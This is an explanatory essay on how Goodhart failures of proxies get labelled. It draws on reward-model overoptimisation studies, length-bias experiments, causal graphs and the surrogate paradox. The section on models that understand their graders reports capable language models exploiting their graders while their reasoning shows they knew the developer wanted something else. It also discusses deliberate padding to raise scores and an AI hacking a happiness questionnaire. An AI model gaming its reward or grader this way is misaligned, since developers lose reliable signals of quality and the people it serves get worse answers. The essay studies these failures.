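That paper is the study of reward models by Gao and colleagues, an early attempt to apply the four labels to measurements. Human judgements were too expensive at the scale they needed, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to define V. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on its choices. They could then compute V for any answer, but if the gold model overrates long answers, its inflated scores count as quality in the experiment. They acknowledge that their set-up leaves out any gap between the preference labels and what people want.

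They raised U in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers to a prompt and the proxy model picks the one with the highest U. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model's parameters so that its answers get a higher U. They measured each method's distance from the original model as d, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so d is about 2.4 at n = 1,000 and 3.2 at n = 60,000.

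Two formulas fitted the results:

- Best-of-n: V = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: V = d(α − β log d)

Here V is the gold score relative to the original model's average, while α and β are positive numbers that depend on the method and the proxy model. In both formulas V rises and then falls. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The decline can be slow. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, V peaks at 1.25 with about 1,400 answers per prompt and is still 1.16 with 60,000.

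### Reading labels off the two terms

If the only problem were independent, normally distributed noise, V would rise by a fixed fraction of any rise in U and would never fall. Gao and colleagues therefore divide the failure into two parts. U rises roughly in proportion to d, and they interpret the difference between its slope and α as regressional failure. They attribute the falling term, β, mostly to extremal failure, because optimisation produces answers unlike those the proxy model was trained on. Larger proxy models had a smaller β, which they take as a sign of greater robustness.

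The regressional part is the less reliable of the two. It relies on U being roughly linear in d, but a straight line fitted the best-of-n scores poorly. Reinforcement learning adds another problem, because α is not the slope at the start of the curve. Since log 1 = 0, α is the value of V at d = 1, and the position of that point depends on whether we measure KL divergence in nats or bits. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, switching from nats to bits raises α by about 4% relative to the slope of U. This small change moves part of the shortfall out of the regressional category only because the unit changed.

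The falling term has a more definite meaning. Suppose developers collect fresh labels and use k proxy models in succession, each for an equal share of the distance. The reinforcement-learning formula then predicts an extra V of βd log k, whichever unit we use. With β = 0.2 and d = 3, using four proxy models instead of one would add about 0.8. On this reading, fresh labels reduce extremal failure but do not change regressional failure. Gao and colleagues derived this result but did not test it, and they assumed that α and β stay the same for each proxy model.

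A decline in V isn't necessarily an extremal failure. Gao and colleagues say that it shows either another kind of failure or noise that breaks their assumptions, and heavy-tailed noise can make V rise and then fall. They expect extremal failure to be the main cause, but the shape of the curve doesn't favour that explanation. A best-of-n result with V below the original average would rule out independent noise of any shape. The formula predicts such a result, but in the example only at about 200 billion answers per prompt. Kwa and colleagues found mostly light tails in two other reward models, which is some evidence against the heavy-tailed explanation.

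V can also fall without any noise, as in Neth's trade-off between happiness and beauty. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, optimised fixed proxy rewards in small artificial environments, so there was no learned reward model to fail. V rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments. In their geometric explanation, the possible policies form a flat-sided solid, and optimisation climbs through it until it meets a side and must then slide along that side.

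For example, suppose a policy chooses nonnegative amounts x and y, with x + 2y at most 3. Let U = x + y and V = x + 3y. The steepest route for U starts at x = y = 0 and reaches the limit at x = y = 1, where U is 2 and V is 4. It then follows the limit to x = 3 and y = 0, which raises U to 3 but lowers V to 3. A rise and fall in V is therefore weak evidence that a proxy model has misjudged unfamiliar answers.

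### Length that helps up to a point, and length that accompanies quality

Gao and colleagues use answer length in hypothetical examples of both extremal and causal failure, though they mention that other experiments of theirs had produced very long answers where short ones would have been better.

In the extremal illustration, longer answers are always better in the training data, so the proxy model learns to score longer answers higher without limit. Beyond some length, extra words stop improving the answer, so V would stop rising. V would fall only if the extra words made the answer worse.

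A small experiment suggests that they might. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 24 people to judge explanations written by a language model, some with planted errors. People correctly judged an estimated 54% of the medium-length faulty explanations, compared with 25% of the short ones and 31% of the long ones. But there were only seven faulty explanations, each for a different question, so the questions may account for much of the difference.

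In the causal illustration, informativeness makes answers both longer and better. The proxy model learns to reward length, and optimisation yields longer answers that are no better. This result follows if training pads the answers, but not if best-of-n picks long answers from those the model already writes, because the long ones will tend to be the informative ones. Manheim and Garrabrant would not call the best-of-n case causal, since nobody has intervened on length.

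The two illustrations can describe the same answers. Suppose a language model has learned five useful facts about a question and usually uses 50 words for each. Its ordinary answers are 50 to 250 words long, with another fact for every extra 50 words. Training then lengthens the answers to 500 words, still with five facts. An analyst who records only length and quality sees quality rise with length only up to 250 words, and calls the failure extremal. If the analyst also counts facts, it becomes clear that quality always depended on them and that training added words without adding facts, so the analyst calls the failure causal.

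Gao and colleagues also say that causal failure would behave much like regressional failure in their data. They treat noise as a special case of causal failure, because noise correlates with the proxy but has no causal connection to the goal. On this view, every regressional failure is also causal, and the difference in slopes measures both. Garrabrant's sampling test distinguishes the two, because selecting cases with a high U removes a causal failure but not a regressional one.

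### The same curve from selection and from training

Comparing the two optimisation methods comes close to that test, because best-of-n only selects among the model's answers, while reinforcement learning changes the model. At equal d, reinforcement learning was much slower both to improve V and to damage it. But when Gao and colleagues plotted V against U, the two methods' curves looked similar.

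If the failure were mainly causal in Garrabrant's sense, V should have fallen short under reinforcement learning but not under best-of-n. It fell short under both, so most of the shortfall is probably regressional or extremal. We can't tell which from this similarity, because both kinds of failure can occur under best-of-n as well as reinforcement learning.

This conclusion holds only if we treat individual answers, rather than parameter settings, as the cases. The curves were also not identical. Reinforcement learning at first needed a larger rise in U to match best-of-n's V, which might reflect a small causal component, but it later reached a higher peak. Equal averages also don't imply similar answers. One method could have favoured padding and the other confident mistakes, and the curves would still match if the two faults had the same effect on U and V.

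### Changing the length and nothing else

More recent work has measured the effect of length more directly, and the simplest measurements are correlations. Across 5,000 prompts with five candidate answers each, *PIKA* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.31 between length and reward. The preferred answer was the longest one for 30.8% of prompts, compared with 20% expected by chance. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which studies AI judges of medical answers, doubling an answer's length was associated with a gain of 1.3 to 3 places in the ranking. Neither result shows that length itself earned the reward, since longer answers may contain more information.

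To separate the two, researchers have language models rewrite answers, but a rewrite also changes other things, such as typos and formatting. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) deal with this by rewriting twice. They have a model lengthen a short answer and then shorten the result, and they compare the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original. Both rewrites have had their typos corrected, so that change cancels out, provided the unwanted changes don't depend on whether the model is lengthening or shortening.

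They checked the method on film reviews by adding typos only to reviews that began with a vowel. The first letter should not affect a reward model's score, but a simple comparison and a single rewrite both showed that it did, and the apparent effect grew as they added more typos. The double rewrite showed almost no effect. When they applied it to leading reward models, the effect of length was much smaller than simple comparisons had suggested, and they conclude that "length bias" may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. If so, padding an answer raises U less than the correlation implies, which leaves less scope for causal failure through length.

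*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used the same double rewriting and also had people judge the pairs. For 100 questions, four reward models preferred the longer version 60.1% of the time on average, while the majority of three human judges preferred it 33.7% of the time. On these pairs, extra length tended to raise U and lower V, which is even worse than in the causal illustration. But the rewrites may have changed more than length. In the paper's example, a sentence about the benefits of exercise gains details about jogging, 30 minutes a day and cortisol, and the reward models may have been responding to those details.

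Quality is easier to judge in mathematics, because a padded solution is still correct. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) had a model expand correct solutions from an average of 171 words to 477, and tested how often five reward models preferred them to incorrect solutions of about 184 words. An older reward model could not tell correct from incorrect solutions at ordinary lengths, but it favoured the correct ones once they were padded. Several newer models were more likely to prefer an incorrect solution when the correct one was padded. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected. A language model trained with these newer reward models might therefore become too brief, and analysts could disagree about how to label that failure, just as they do with long answers.

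AI judges differ in the same way. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), three judges favoured answers that had been expanded without new facts, while a fourth, Claude, slightly disfavoured them. All four nearly always preferred a complete answer to one cut to 40% of its length. A judge can evidently value completeness without valuing padding, so a preference for longer answers does not by itself show a bias.

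Human preferences are harder to interpret. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked lawyers to compare legal documents that a language model had written at different levels of quality. The better document was also the longer one in 99.3% of the original pairs. A follow-up with 300 pairs replaced the weaker document with a new one longer than the better document, and the better document's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. If the swap reversed the contribution of length and changed nothing else, length accounts for 13.3 of the 20.3 percentage points by which the original win rate exceeded 50%, and other differences account for the remaining 7.

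Yang and colleagues caution that the longer replacements may have contained more useful analysis. In their original pairs, the kind of data a reward model has to learn from, length and quality are so closely tied that a model that rewards length and one that rewards quality would rank almost every pair the same way. If V is whatever lawyers prefer, some of the extra length may be part of the goal. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) also leaves open whether human preference is independent of length.

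### Reward models with a causal graph built in

Causal reward modelling is meant to make U depend only on features that cause quality. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), the training data include pairs of answers that differ in one cause of quality, and pairs that differ only in irrelevant features and are labelled "tie". Bharadwaj and colleagues instead trained reward models to prefer good answers to artificially padded bad ones. This reduced the preference for length by about 15 percentage points, but disagreement with human judges fell by only 3.4 points, which could be due to chance.

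The causal reward model in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) gave nearly constant rewards to mathematical answers of different lengths, with a standard deviation of 0.03. That is a good result if the long and short answers were equally good, but a sound reward model should give longer answers higher scores on questions where they are more informative.

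The developer therefore has to decide which features count as irrelevant. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) calls a feature spurious if it adds no information about V once we know the prompt and the other features in the model. By this definition, length may be spurious in a model that includes informativeness but relevant in one that leaves it out. The definition also depends on the data, so length can be spurious in some collections of answers but not others.

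They also found that penalising length can cause a different failure. They trained a small language model with a reward that fell as answers got longer. The answers became shorter, as intended, so a developer who tracked only length would have counted this as a success. But the answers also became more overconfident, and the model got fewer open-ended factual questions right. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels.

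Lamparth and colleagues prove that a developer can't tell from a fixed set of test answers whether a method removed a bias, moved it to another feature or overcorrected, even knowing the true V of every answer. The trained model will produce answers outside that set, and the developer has to examine those for several features at once. None of the 30 published methods they surveyed came with the evidence needed to show that it had removed a bias.

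### Models that understand their graders

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained a language model on a proxy that directly rewarded length, legal jargon and citations. On yes-or-no legal questions, the model's average response grew from 107 words to 193, and its accuracy fell from 50% to 7%. Accuracy fell almost entirely because the model stopped giving properly formatted answers. The proxy kept rewarding length up to about 308 words, but the experiment cut off every response at 256 tokens (words or parts of words), and the yes or no was supposed to come last.

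An analyst could call this failure extremal, because length was harmless until it reached the limit, or causal, because training increased length without improving the legal reasoning. Sahoo and Shenk call it strategic abstention, which sounds more adversarial, but they acknowledge that they can't yet tell whether the model learned to avoid committing to an answer or just reached the limit before giving one. Testing the trained model with a higher limit would distinguish these explanations.

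Gao and colleagues set the adversarial label aside because they thought the models of 2022 were too weak to actively manipulate a reward model. That assumption still seems right for their experiment but is no longer safe in general. More capable models have since exploited their graders while writing out reasoning that showed they understood how the grader worked and that the developer wanted something else.

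A researcher who repeated the experiment with such a model would need other grounds for excluding the adversarial label. If its answers grew longer, training might have reinforced long answers, or the model might have worked out that the grader gives longer answers higher scores and padded them deliberately. The answers and the curve of V against U could be the same in both cases. Even deliberate padding would not show that the failure was adversarial, because an adversary needs a goal of its own, and a model that pads to get a high score may be pursuing the goal its developer trained into it.

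## What data and experiments can settle

Analysts often disagree about a label because they don't know what causes what. In such cases the question has a right answer, and evidence could reveal it. Mateusz goes further, arguing that someone who always maximised expected utility could run into Goodhart problems only through ignorance or limited computing power. But the records a regulator already has can be insufficient to determine the direction of even a single causal arrow.

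### Three graphs that fit the same records

In the pedometer example, step count U and fitness V each have mean 0 and variance 1, and they correlate at 0.6. At least three causal graphs would produce these data:

- V → U, with U = 0.6V + 0.8N.
- U ← X → V, with U = 0.775X + 0.632N₁ and V = 0.775X + 0.632N₂. Here X is a hidden cause, such as free time, which lets people walk more and also exercise more.
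- U → V, with V = 0.6U + 0.8E.

The variables on the right of each equation are independent and follow a standard normal distribution. With a hidden cause, the correlation between U and V is 0.775 × 0.775, which is again 0.6. Jointly normal variables with the same means, variances and correlation have the same joint distribution, so a million more records wouldn't distinguish the three graphs, but interventions would.

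| Graph | Average V among people with U = 2 | Average V after setting U to 2 | Average U after setting V to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| V → U | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| U ← X → V | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| U → V | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 |

Setting a variable cuts the arrows that point into it. If the employer sets U, V changes only if U causes it. If the employer sets V, perhaps with rowing machines that build fitness without adding steps, U changes only if V causes it. If neither experiment changes the other variable, something hidden must affect both.

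An employer who only wants to know whether more walking would make staff fitter does not need the rowing machines. Neither does an analyst who only wants a label, because Garrabrant's causal label covers both V → U and U ← X → V. The difference between these two structures matters more to an employer looking for a better way to improve fitness. If free time (X) is the hidden cause, shorter hours could raise both walking and fitness, and setting X to 2 would bring each of them to 1.55.

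### What passive data can separate

*Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models* (Verma and Pearl, 1990) gives a general rule for graphs without loops. Two graphs can produce the same passive data if they have the same links, ignoring direction, and the same unlinked colliders. An unlinked collider is a variable with arrows from two others that aren't linked to each other. Otherwise, the graphs differ in which variables are independent of which. For example, a → b → c, a ← b ← c and a ← b → c are equivalent because a and c correlate until we hold b fixed. In a → b ← c, however, a and c are independent when we don't hold b fixed.

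*Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) uses the term "Markov equivalence class" for the set of graphs that could have produced a given distribution. According to *Equivalent Causal Models* (2020), graphs in the same class share only some of their causal relations, and their equations can differ completely. Verma and Pearl also extend their rule to hidden variables. Under the extended rule, U ← X → V is equivalent to the other two graphs if nobody observes X.

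Measuring one more variable can sometimes distinguish causal graphs that fit the existing data equally well, without an experiment. Let D be the length of the walk to the office, which correlates with step count (U) at 0.48. If steps cause fitness (V), the graph is D → U → V, and D correlates with V at 0.48 × 0.6 = 0.29. If fitness causes steps, U is a collider, and D and V are uncorrelated. A sample of 100 people would detect a correlation of 0.29 about five times in six. D and V are also uncorrelated if a hidden cause drives both U and V, so D can't distinguish those last two graphs. But it does show whether walking builds fitness, which is what the employer wanted to know.

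This shortcut assumes that nothing else, such as living in the countryside, connects D with fitness. Two connections could also cancel each other out and hide a real effect. Verma and Pearl cite an argument that exact cancellation almost never happens, but in a sample of 100, a near cancellation is enough to hide the effect.

Hauser and Bühlmann (2011) prove in *Characterization and Greedy Learning of Interventional Markov Equivalence Classes* that, under reasonable assumptions, experiments can distinguish between causal graphs that passive data cannot. But Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012) explain in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary* that randomising a variable shows what it influences but hides what normally influences it.

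### Testing the employer's scheme

Members of the employer's scheme averaged U = 2 and V = 0, although the old relation predicted a V of 1.2. On the regressional reading, the employer picked them from an unusually noisy pool. On the causal reading, the employer moved the car park. On the extremal reading, walking builds fitness only until U reaches 1.9. These readings make different predictions about three measurements:

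| Measurement | Regressional | Causal | Extremal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average V of untouched ordinary staff with U = 2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | About 0 |
| Rise in V when a longer walk adds 0.8 to a low U | 0 | 0 | 0.48 |
| Standard deviation of U in the pool the members came from | About 5 | About 1 | About 1 |

The top row applies Garrabrant's sampling test to people who reached U = 2 without help from the employer. Fitness varies among them with a standard deviation of 0.8, so the average of ten people would normally be within 0.5 of the true mean, close enough to tell 1.2 from 0. Only about 1 ordinary person in 90 has a step count between 1.9 and 2.1, so to find ten, the employer would need about 900 pedometers but only ten fitness tests. The test is impossible if the car park has already moved for everyone and nobody recorded fitness beforehand.

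For the middle row, the employer has to change N alone, at random, for instance by drawing lots for parking spaces. Suppose the employer uses lots to assign half of the staff with below-average step counts to a distant car park, which adds 0.8 to their U. If steps build fitness, their V should rise by 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. Choosing people who walk little keeps everyone well below the supposed break at 1.9. The employer would need a little over 50 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the usual 5% significance level, and would have to wait months for fitness to respond.

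Changing N alone is hard, because staff with a longer walk may get up earlier and sleep less, and the lost sleep could lower their fitness. To raise U, the employer has to add real steps. Shaking a pedometer would add the same 0.8 to the step count but leave fitness unchanged under every interpretation.

The bottom row is the easiest to check because it requires only step counts. With noise coefficient s, the standard deviation of U is √(0.36 + s²), which is 1 for the ordinary staff and about 5 for the pool required by the regressional reading. A random sample of 20 candidates would easily show the difference. A pool in which fitness varied enormously would also have a wide spread of step counts, but its members with U = 2 would have averaged a V of more than 3. The check is possible only if the employer kept records of the rejected candidates as well as the successful ones. When the optimiser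 is a training process that changes a model's parameters, there may be no pool to sample from.

Some experiments do irreversible damage. *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* mentions planners who remove birds for eating crops, forgetting that the birds also eat pests. If the planners remove the birds from the whole country, they can't put them back when the pests multiply. A trial on one farm would be safer, but birds from neighbouring farms might eat the pests there and make the policy look harmless.

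In other cases nobody observes V. *Goodhart Taxonomy* suggests optimising one proxy and estimating the goal with another whose error is independent. Suppose resting pulse, scored so that higher means fitter, follows Q = 0.6V + 0.8M, where M is independent of N. Ordinary staff with U = 2 would average Q = 0.72, while the scheme's members would average 0. The employer could then detect the shortfall without a full fitness test. However, the independence of M and N is a causal assumption. If long walks slow the pulse without improving the kind of fitness the employer cares about, Q will rise with U and hide the failure.

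### Manheim's doubt

Garrabrant advises using statistical methods to check that a proxy causes the goal before acting on it. In *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, Manheim replies that we can't infer causal structure well even from randomised trials, unless we test "the full factorial set of cases", meaning every combination of settings. Ten on/off variables have 1,024 combinations, and 20 have more than a million. Manheim adds that inferring causal structure is NP-hard, which means roughly that no known method solves every case in manageable time as the number of variables grows.

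In some systems, experimenters have to test combinations of causes. *Additive Causal Bandits with Unknown Graph* (2023) describes an outcome that is the same for every combination of its causes except one, so an experimenter can only try combinations blindly until one works. With ten on/off causes, that would take about 1,000 attempts on average.

Eberhardt and colleagues give much smaller numbers. If there are no hidden common causes and no feedback, log₂N + 1 experiments are enough to find the whole graph of N variables. For 16 variables that means five experiments, compared with 15 if researchers randomise only one variable at a time. But four of the five randomise eight variables at once, which creates 256 combinations per experiment if each variable is either on or off. Eberhardt and colleagues also assume that researchers have enough data to recognise every independence correctly, so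 even a few experiments may require a huge number of subjects.

A regulator with one decision to make doesn't need the whole causal graph. If the employer assigns parking spaces at random, comparing the fitness of employees who park near and far gives the average effect of a longer walk, whatever the other arrows in the graph are. *Incorporating structural uncertainty in causal decision making* (2025) similarly suggests that people who have to work from several possible graphs concentrate on the direct causes of the variable they will set and of the outcome.

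The appeal to NP-hardness is weaker. A reader asked Manheim in what sense causal discovery is NP-hard. The reader could think only of embedding a hard puzzle in the world, or of the difficulty of calculating with Bayesian networks (causal graphs with probabilities attached). Manheim pointed to a paper on decisions under unclear causality and acknowledged not being an expert in computational complexity.

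A proven hardness result comes close to the claim. Chickering, Meek and Heckerman (2012), in *Large-Sample Learning of Bayesian Networks is NP-Hard*, prove that finding the simplest network that can represent a distribution is NP-hard, even for someone who can look up every independence instantly. But Claassen, Mooij and Heskes (2013), in *Learning Sparse Causal Models is not NP-hard*, show that this doesn't carry over to causal discovery in sparse graphs, where each variable has only a few links. The hardness proof relies on every link in a Bayesian network being a one-way arrow. A causal model can also use a two-headed arrow for a hidden common cause, which removes the difficulty.

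With N variables and at most k links each, the method of Claassen and colleagues needs on the order of N^(2(k+2)) independence tests in the worst case. That is about 10 billion tests for ten variables with three links each, so a problem that is not NP-hard can still be impractical to solve. The method also relies only on independences, so it could not distinguish V → U from U → V if those were the only variables. Still, computation is rarely the obstacle in a dispute about labels. Three variables have only 25 possible graphs without loops or hidden causes, which an analyst could list by hand. Hidden causes and scarce data are much better reasons for Manheim's doubt.

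Other readers proposed ways to act despite the uncertainty. One thought that a well-designed AI would recognise the risk of causal failure and act cautiously when the risk was high. Manheim agreed that this might work when the system can tell that it doesn't understand the causes. Another suggested that the AI explain how its plan would raise the proxy. If the proxy is a happiness score from an online questionnaire and the plan is to hack the questionnaire, people can see the problem without knowing anything about hacking. Manheim answered that people often don't understand the domain well enough to judge such explanations.

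Manheim's main worry is that an action can change the causal structure itself, in which case a correct graph of the old system won't help. An example in Weinberger's *Homeostasis and Causal Control* (2025) shows how easily this can happen. Heating a gas in a sealed container raises its pressure, but if the gas is under a movable piston, heating raises its volume instead. Someone who experimented on the sealed container and then fitted a piston would have a graph that was correct for the original setup but not for the new one.

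### Proxies as a problem in causal inference

Medical researchers have long faced the same difficulty. They often judge a treatment by a surrogate (U), such as blood pressure, because the outcome that matters (V), such as survival, takes years to observe. Randomising the treatment doesn't randomise the surrogate, so something unmeasured may still affect both the surrogate and the outcome, as *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (2017) points out.

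The result can be the surrogate paradox. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) describes a version in which the treatment raises U on average and U raises V on average, but the treatment lowers V. Suppose walking one unit more would make 60 of 100 staff one unit fitter and the other 40, who have bad knees, one unit less fit. If everyone walked one unit more, average fitness would rise by 0.2. But only the people with bad knees drive to work, so moving the car park makes only them walk one unit more. Average steps rise by 0.4 and average fitness falls by 0.4, even if the employer followed Garrabrant's advice and confirmed that steps raise fitness on average.

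*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions that together rule out the paradox:

- With or without the treatment, people with a higher U tend to have a higher V.
- The treatment makes it at least as likely that U will exceed any given level.
- Among people with the same U, those who had the treatment do at least as well as those who didn't.

Moving the car park violates the last condition. Records show that people with a higher U tend to have a higher V, and the move only adds steps. Average fitness can therefore fall only if staff after the move are less fit than staff who had the same step count before it. But to find this out, the employer has to measure fitness after the move, which the pedometers were meant to make unnecessary. Researchers can use evidence from earlier trials of similar treatments, provided the relation between U and V carries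 over. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) cites recent work on how far that assumption can fail before the paradox becomes possible.

Machine-learning researchers have begun to ask similar questions. Majka and colleagues conclude that ignoring the causal structure can make the proxy diverge from the goal. A developer who accepts this still has to find out which structure applies.

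High accuracy on ordinary cases won't settle the matter. *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (2026) proves that a surrogate can predict the goal almost perfectly across all candidates and still rank a worst possible candidate first. Even an unbiased surrogate overestimates the candidate it ranks first, and the error grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of candidates. Searching 10,000 candidates instead of 100 therefore makes that error about 40% larger. Correcting the surrogate against a sample of true outcomes can help, but *proxymate* (2026) warns that the correction can leave the bias intact or amplify it if the sample isn't representative. For example, a correction fitted to office staff would probably overrate the fitness of postmen.

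*Surrogate Metric Evaluation is a Causal Inference Problem* compares optimising a proxy to the Watt governor, which lets less steam into an engine as the engine speeds up. Weinberger argues that the governor adjusts the steam supply to match the load, rather than holding the engine's speed constant, as most accounts say it does. Forcing the speed to a fixed value would prevent this adjustment. Verma and Pearl's rule applies only to graphs without loops, so it does not cover this kind of feedback. A regulator who reads U, acts, and then reads U again is also part of a feedback loop.

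The talk's test is whether gains in the proxy still bring matching gains in the goal. It can distinguish graphs that the correlation Majka and El-Mhamdi track under selection cannot. In all three graphs of steps and fitness, U and V stay positively correlated at any threshold on U. But if the employer raises everyone's steps by one unit, average fitness rises by 0.6 in the graph where steps cause fitness and doesn't change in the other two. The talk offers a way to frame the problem, but regulators still have to measure the match themselves.

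The employer could move the car park a little further away each month and test a few people's fitness each time. If walking stops helping at U = 1.9, the tests should show it soon after the average passes that point. But if fitness takes six months to respond, the car park will have moved six more times before anyone notices.

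## Does the taxonomy describe the world or the model?

The earlier examples suggest a general argument that a label depends on the analyst's model as well as on the failure:

1. A failure has a label only once somebody has specified the variables, the arrows between them, the reference population and what the optimiser did.
2. Two models of the same events can both be accurate while differing in detail.
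3. Some pairs of accurate models give the same failure different labels.
4. So the label does not belong to the failure alone.

The first premise follows from the definitions of the labels, because each definition relies on at least one of these things. People often label failures without drawing a graph, but they still have to make the same assumptions. The other premises are more open to dispute. Even if they are true, someone could object that one model in each pair is the right one to use.

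### Accurate models that disagree

Philosophers of causation have discussed the second premise at length. Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, hold that the choice of variables is partly subjective, because no set is uniquely correct. After a serious road accident, for example, a traffic engineer might blame the design of the road, a sociologist the pub beside it, and a psychologist the driver's recent break-up. Each answer is reasonable, and a suitable choice of variables will accommodate any of them. Once a modeller has chosen the variables, though, the world determines which equations are true of them, because the equations predict the results of interventions, and people can in principle check those predictions.

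Those answers are compatible, but accurate models can also give conflicting ones. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Neither ever misses, and Suzy's rock arrives first. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, a simple model has one equation:

- Bottle shatters = max(Suzy throws, Billy throws)

A more detailed model adds a variable for each rock hitting the intact bottle:

- Suzy hits = Suzy throws
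- Billy hits = min(Billy throws, 1 − Suzy hits)
- Bottle shatters = max(Suzy hits, Billy hits)

The two models predict the same outcome for the bottle under every combination of throws. Halpern and Hitchcock use a definition under which, roughly, one event causes another if the second depends on the first under suitable circumstances. In the simple model both throws count as causes, because whether the bottle breaks depends on either throw when the other person doesn't throw. In the detailed model only Suzy's throw counts. Halpern and Hitchcock consider the simple model inadequate because it cannot distinguish Suzy's rock arriving first from both rocks arriving together. So a model can correctly predict the results of interventions and still be a poor choice.

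McDonald, in *Apt Causal Models and the Relativity of Actual Causation*, argues that even a causal model's accuracy depends on which possibilities the modeller says it covers. In McDonald's example, Alice is a pigeon who pecks only at scarlet things and lives in the yard of a factory that makes only scarlet and cyan paint chips. A model in which red chips make Alice peck is accurate for the yard, where every red chip is scarlet. If chips could be any colour, the model would be inaccurate, because Alice would ignore a crimson one.

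The classification of a Goodhart failure similarly depends on the reference population. Suppose a keeper wants Alice to peck (V), uses the redness of the chips as a proxy (U), and paints a chip crimson. Alice ignores it. An analyst whose model covers only the factory's chips could say that the keeper went outside the range where redness predicted pecking, and call the failure extremal. Another analyst's model might cover chips of any colour and include the pigment as a variable. This analyst would call the failure causal, because the factory's scarlet pigment both made chips red and made Alice peck, while the keeper produced redness with a different pigment.

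### Total cholesterol and step counts

A variable can also mislead by combining two things with different effects. Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, give a hypothetical example in which one kind of cholesterol, LDL, causes heart disease and another, HDL, prevents it:

| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Chance of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 40% |
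| High | Low | Medium | 10% |
| Low | High | Medium | 80% |
| High | High | High | 30% |

In their example, 20% of people have high HDL and 40% have high LDL, independently of each other. People with medium total cholesterol therefore have a 61% chance of heart disease on average. But if a doctor sets somebody's total to medium, the chance becomes either 10% or 80%, depending on how the doctor does it. A randomised trial would measure the effect of whichever drug or diet the researchers used, but its data would not show that another way of reaching the same total could have the opposite effect.

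Combining variables does no harm when the components have the same effect. In a second version of the example, the chance of heart disease depends only on the total, so every way of setting the total to medium has the same effect on heart disease. How the total is set would still matter for a disease that HDL alone causes. *But where do the variables of my causal model come from*, which explains a 2017 paper by Rubenstein, says more generally that a high-level variable is a good choice if every way of setting it to a given value has the same effect on the outcome in question.

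Many proxies fail this condition. Suppose a step count (U) is the sum of brisk steps (B) and slow steps (S), measured in thousands above or below the average. Each thousand brisk steps a day adds one point of fitness (V), and slow steps add nothing. If B and S vary independently and equally among ordinary staff, a person with 4,000 more steps than average is on average 2 points fitter. An employer who wants everyone to walk 4,000 more steps could do so in several ways:

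| Method | Average rise in V |
|---|---|
| Start a running club | 4 |
| Move the car park further away | 0 |
| Use both, for 2,000 steps each | 2 |

So "the effect of raising the step count" has no single value. Suppose the employer tests the running club in a randomised trial, concludes that steps build fitness, and then moves the car park instead, but fitness doesn't improve. An analyst who records only U and V has experimental evidence for an arrow from U to V, and may label the failure extremal because the relation seems to have broken down in new conditions. An analyst who separates brisk from slow steps will label it causal, because the employer raised a part of U that has no effect on V.

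This example shows how a combined proxy misleads, but it only weakly supports the third premise. The model with a single step count fails Rubenstein's condition, so one could say it was never accurate. The same is true of some earlier disputes, in which one analyst didn't know about the car park.

Cases in which neither analyst gets any result wrong support the third premise better. When a developer trained a language model on readers' ratings, the failure was causal if each summary counted as a case and regressional if each parameter setting did, and both analysts accepted every number. The teacher who altered marks can be described as the regulator or as an agent regulated by the head, and a more detailed account of the mark book would not show that either description was false. The premise is therefore true of at least some failures.

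### Is the most detailed model the right one?

One reply is that when two accurate models disagree, we should use the more detailed one. This works well for the thrown rocks and for cholesterol. Halpern and Hitchcock suggest that a model is detailed enough once adding more variables stops changing the verdict. They suspect that an added variable matters mainly when it creates a new path from cause to effect. For instance, adding a small brush fire between a lightning strike and a forest fire leaves the lightning a cause of the forest fire.

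However, Halpern (2014) shows in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* that as variables are added to a model, the answer to whether one event caused another can alternate between yes and no infinitely often, even if the additions preserve all the relations among the original variables. Under suitable assumptions about which situations are normal, though, adding a variable can change the answer from yes to no but never back again.

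Those assumptions also require a judgement about what is normal. If somebody leaves work at the usual time, meets unusually bad traffic and gets home ten minutes late, we blame the traffic instead of the departure time because only the traffic was abnormal. Halpern and Hitchcock point out that "normal" can refer to statistics, social conventions or moral obligations, and that a modeller has to justify the choice. An analyst makes a similar choice when deciding where a proxy's ordinary range ends. Halpern's result also concerns verdicts about causes, so it doesn't show that Goodhart labels would settle in the same way.

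A bigger problem with always preferring more detail is that a model of every molecule in the office would have no variables for the employer, the pedometer or fitness. None of the four labels would apply until somebody specified which arrangements of molecules counted as fit people.

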